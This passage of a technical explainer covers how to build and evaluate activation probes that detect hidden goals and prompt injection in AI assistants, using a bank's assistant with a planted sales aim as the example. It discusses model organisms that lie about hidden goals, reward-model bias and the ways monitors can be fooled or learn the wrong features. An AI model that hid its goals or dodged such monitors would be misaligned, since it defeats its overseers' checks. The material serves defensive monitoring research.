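Unlike in these tests, the correct answer for a goal detector depends on the model as well as on the text. If the bank changes "customer" to "bank" in the assistant's instructions, the assistant may ignore the change, so the bank has to check the assistant's advice before it labels the pair.

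A cleaner different-goal pair uses the same text with two models, as in the hidden-goal denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. When only one of two model organisms had the goal, its denials were lies and the other model's were honest. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

Two models also differ in ways unrelated to the goal in question, so a probe could pass such a test by detecting some other trace of one model's training. Each model should therefore deny both a goal it has and a goal it lacks, as the organisms did in the same study's main test, so that the probe cannot pass just by identifying the model.

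The training data for that probe also cross every feature with every other. In much of the data, an assistant first answers a question and then says whether its answer was accurate. The data contain all four combinations of true and false for these two replies, so an earlier lie doesn't reveal whether the final reply is a lie. The researchers also included equal numbers of true and false final replies, controlled for conversation length and number of messages, and capped each of the 28 kinds of material at 8,000 examples.

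Crossing the features would have prevented the bank's earlier mistake with tone. The probe learned from a pushy assistant with the sales aim, whose activations were (3, 1), and a polite, honest one, whose activations were (0, 0). Suppose the bank adds the two missing combinations, a polite assistant with the sales aim at (0, 1) and a pushy, honest one at (3, 0). The line that separates the aims by the widest margin no longer depends on the first activation. On the same scale as before, its weights are (0, 10) and its constant is −5. Both assistants with the sales aim get a sum of 5 and a score of 0.99, and both honest ones get a sum of −5 and a score of 0.01.

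Before using its pairs, the bank should try to classify them without the model, using only features such as text length, position in the conversation and word counts. If that works, the pairs differ in some superficial way that a probe could learn instead of the goal. Kale and Vishwanath used this check to show that the usual test for injection probes is weak.

### How closely must the pairs match?

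The same study shows why approximate matches are not good enough. Training on clean twins had cut false alarms on such twins to 22%. Training on an equal number of attack-free moments from other points in the tasks cut them only from 57% to 45%, so most of the improvement came from the matching.

An invariance learned from one kind of pair also carries over only partly to others. The final probe, trained on harmless notices in one of the attackers' formats, wrongly flagged 11% of new notices in that format. When Kale and Vishwanath put the notices into two other formats, it wrongly flagged 49%. This was still much better than the 92% for the same classifier without the extra data, but a designer who had tested only the familiar format would have greatly underestimated the rate of false alarms. Each row of the bank's table therefore needs several varieties, and the bank should save some of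 them for testing.

Both members of a pair must also be in the training set or both in the test set. One clean moment can be paired with many attacks, so the researchers dropped any test attack whose clean moment had been used to train the probe.

Even a careful edit can change more than intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) deals with this problem in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during its training. In some of the paper's training pairs, the answers differ mainly in one quality that matters, and the reward model is trained to score the better one higher. But improving an answer may also change its style, so other pairs are labelled "tie". The method makes a tie by attaching two answers to a question that neither addresses. Both answers are then equally useless, whatever their style, so training on these pairs corrects a reward model that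 has learned to favour bullet points. For the bank, pairs of polite and pushy replies from the same honest assistant would serve as ties.

### Can a detector learn an invariance without pairs?

The bank also has thousands of recorded sessions, but it can't edit one to show what would have happened if the assistant had been more polite, because the customer would have replied differently. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) works out what ordinary data can and cannot show in this situation.

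Let X be what the detector reads and Z a feature that should not matter, here the tone. X(z) is what the detector would have read if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A detector f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

leaving aside cases with probability zero. Nobody can check this directly, since each session happened with only one tone. But an invariant detector can depend only on the part of X that Z does not affect, and this has consequences for its scores that ordinary data can show.

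The consequences depend on how the *label*, the correct answer the detector should predict, arises. Film reviewers form an opinion and then write a review expressing it, so the label (the number of stars) causes the features of the text. When readers vote on whether a product review was helpful, they have already read it, so the features cause the label.

| How the label arises | Condition on an invariant detector |
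|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Among cases with the same label, the scores don't depend on Z |
| The features cause the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label | Over all cases together, the scores don't depend on Z |

Requiring both conditions can rule out a good predictor, because it may fail the one that doesn't apply. Suppose readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or about a book. All book reviews are cheerful, all others are gloomy, and half of each kind are well written. A predictor that judges only the writing ignores mood. It approves half the cheerful reviews and half the gloomy ones, so it meets the condition over all cases.

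Among the reviews that readers marked helpful, however, the same predictor approves half of the cheerful ones and all of the gloomy ones, because readers mark a gloomy review helpful only if it is well written. A test that compared approval rates for cheerful and gloomy reviews within this group would therefore reject a predictor with exactly the right invariance.

(The condition within labels can also apply when the features cause the label. This happens if the link between Z and the label comes only from how someone selected the data, and the part of X that Z affects adds nothing to the prediction.)

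### The condition for the bank's detector

When the bank plants an aim in a copy of its assistant and then records the activations, the aim helps to produce the activations. The label causes the features, so the condition within labels applies. Suppose the bank has recorded 200 sessions, and most of its examples of the sales aim happen to be pushy:

| | Sales aim | Customer aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 80 | 20 |
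| Polite | 20 | 80 |

A perfect detector flags 80% of the pushy sessions and 20% of the polite ones. Tone makes no difference within each aim, because the detector flags every session with the sales aim and no others. It therefore meets the right condition but fails the one over all cases. To meet both, it would have to flag equally many sessions of each tone. If it flagged 50 of each, it would miss at least 30 pushy sessions with the sales aim and wrongly flag at least 30 polite honest ones. Any other equal number would also produce at least 60 errors in the 200 sessions.

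If employees produced the labels by reading transcripts and judging whether the assistant was selling, the text would cause the label, and the other condition might be the right one. The bank therefore needs to record where each label came from.

Whoever builds the detector also has to decide whether it should ignore tone. If the sales aim itself makes assistants pushier, a detector that ignores tone loses useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues show that this can reduce accuracy even when the evidence would help in every setting, and they leave the choice to the analyst. For a hidden goal, the loss seems worth accepting, because an assistant can easily change its tone, and a polite assistant with the sales aim is harder to catch than a pushy one.

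To train for the condition, the designer adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

total = prediction error + λ × (d₁ + d₂).

Here d₁ measures how much the score distributions of pushy and polite sessions differ when the sessions have the sales aim, and d₂ does the same for the customer aim. Each is zero if the two distributions are the same. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

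Veitch and colleagues found that the choice of penalty made a clear difference. They marked common words in product reviews, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxxx", so that the mark correlated with the product's rating. After training with the matching penalty, changing the marks flipped 1.4% of predictions. With the wrong penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and the penalty reduced flips only by greatly reducing accuracy. In another test on real reviews, the wrong penalty made the model *more* sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

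*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies such a penalty to reward models, which often favour long answers. Because length can take many values, the method sorts answers into bins by length, without first separating them by label, and compares the scores of every pair of bins. This suits a reward model if its labels come from people who read the answers before rating them, but it would be the wrong penalty for aims the bank has planted. To make its detector ignore session length, the bank would have to compare the bins within each aim.

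Even the right condition is weaker than the invariance it stands for, because it compares groups rather than individual cases. Suppose changing the tone of 100 sessions would clear 10 that the detector had flagged and flag 10 it had cleared. The share of flagged sessions would stay the same, so comparing verdicts between the groups would show no problem, even though 20 verdicts had changed. The bank therefore still needs some true pairs for testing.

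### Why consistency is not enough

A penalty on changes can also be too strong. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with a penalty for relying on words such as "not". A moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model had done worst. When they made the penalty too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, and its accuracy on that group fell to zero. Similarly, a goal detector that always reports "safe" would satisfy every invariance in the bank's table.

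Richer consistency rules can exclude constant answers. The best-known attempt concerns truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tries to find a direction for truth in a model's activations without any labels. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

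(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises a probe that gives both texts a substantial probability. The method relies on the idea that few features of a language model other than truth are consistent in this way.

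*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both terms perfectly. For example, a probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 for the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms are 0, their lowest possible value, even though the probe's output depends only on the number of letters and not on truth.

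The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave a model with 70 billion parameters prompts containing film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones without the added words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy on the reviews to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes identified the random word perfectly.

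In a more realistic version, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right information, but the unsupervised methods had found whichever feature stood out most.

Better consistency rules might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem with Alice to persist, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, which are also consistent. Goals probably raise the same difficulty. To advise a customer, the assistant has to represent what the customer wants and perhaps what the bank wants. A rule that nobody can both want and not want to sell a loan applies equally to the customer, the bank and the assistant, so it can't identify which goal is the assistant's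 own.

The bank can adapt these experiments to test its own detector. It could mention an invented manager's aims in the prompts, favouring the bank in half the sessions and the customer in the other half, regardless of the assistant's aim. If the verdicts follow the manager's aims, the probe has learned to track those instead of the assistant's. The bank also needs labelled different-goal pairs, because agreement between verdicts cannot show that the detector responds to the goal.

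### Counting the failures

Suppose the bank has trained its probe, chosen a threshold and collected 400 new pairs. The verdict flips in 10 of the 200 same-goal pairs (5%), and the detector fails to tell the two assistants apart in 60 of the 200 different-goal pairs (30%). The table compares these error rates with those of some useless detectors and a perfect one.

| Detector | Same-goal pairs that flip | Different-goal pairs it fails |
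|---|---|---|
| The bank's probe | 5% | 30% |
| Always "safe" | 0% | 100% |
| Always "harmful" | 0% | 100% |
| A coin toss for each case | 50% | 75% |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% |

The constant detectors beat the bank's probe in the first column, so that column means little without the second. (The coin toss fails 75% of the different-goal pairs because it has to get both verdicts right.)

The 60 failures can have different causes. Suppose the probe cleared both assistants in 48 pairs and flagged both in 12. That means it flagged the sales aim in 152 of 200 cases (76%) and the customer aim in 12 of 200 (6%). Most failures are misses, and a lower threshold might catch some of them but cause more false alarms. If the two assistants in a pair have nearly the same score, changing the threshold won't help, and the bank needs a better probe.

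The 10 flips also need sorting by the kind of change. If 20 of the same-goal pairs were translations into Swahili and 8 of the flips occurred there, the flip rate is 40% for Swahili and about 1% for everything else, even though the overall rate is 5%. The same-goal pairs should also include many in which both assistants have the sales aim, because a detector that rarely flags anything will seldom flip on two honest assistants. The label flip rates of guard models also suggest that rewording tends to change verdicts of "harmful" more often than other verdicts.

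Both rates depend on the threshold, so the bank has to measure them at the one it will use. In Kale and Vishwanath's tests, the standard injection probe flagged 98% of the harmless look-alikes at a threshold of 0.5, and 22% of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of normal material. The probe still reacted to formatting, but most of the look-alikes scored below the stricter threshold.

The choice of threshold can change which of two detectors seems better. When the researchers took the threshold from the training applications, the probe trained on matched pairs caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications and the standard probe caught 80%. When they set the threshold using ordinary traffic from the new application, the matched-pair probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%.

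### What a clean result proves

The bank's rates are approximate because it has only 200 pairs of each kind. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 9% for the 5% rate and roughly 24% to 37% for the 30% rate.

A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent pairs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is about 5%, so a test with no failures in 300 pairs gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a failure.

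This calculation holds only for pairs drawn at random from the same source as the cases the bank cares about. If an employee thought up the 300 pairs, the bank can't use a clean result to estimate the failure rate with real customers precisely. Such pairs are still valuable because they can include rare and dangerous cases that a random sample would miss, but the bank should report them separately. A different-goal pair made from planted aims is never quite a random draw, since nobody has a supply of assistants with natural hidden goals to sample from.

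The pairs also have to be independent. If a program makes 300 pairs by filling different names into ten sentences, they test little more than ten cases. Kale and Vishwanath accounted for this dependence by resampling whole tasks instead of single cases when they estimated their uncertainty.

The format of the test also matters. Demir and colleagues trained a model to predict similar next words for both prompts in a pair. It did well on benchmarks with fixed answer choices, but its open-ended answers to the two prompts began similarly and then diverged. A detector for long advice sessions therefore needs to be tested on pairs of long advice sessions.

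Gardner and colleagues point out that tests of this kind can show that a model's boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can try every nearby case. This limit becomes more serious once the bank uses the results to retrain the probe. If it retrains on the 70 failed pairs and tests on the same 400, a better score may only mean that the probe has learned those 70. The bank needs new test pairs after every repair, and it should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model's weights, as Duan recommends for activation monitors in general.
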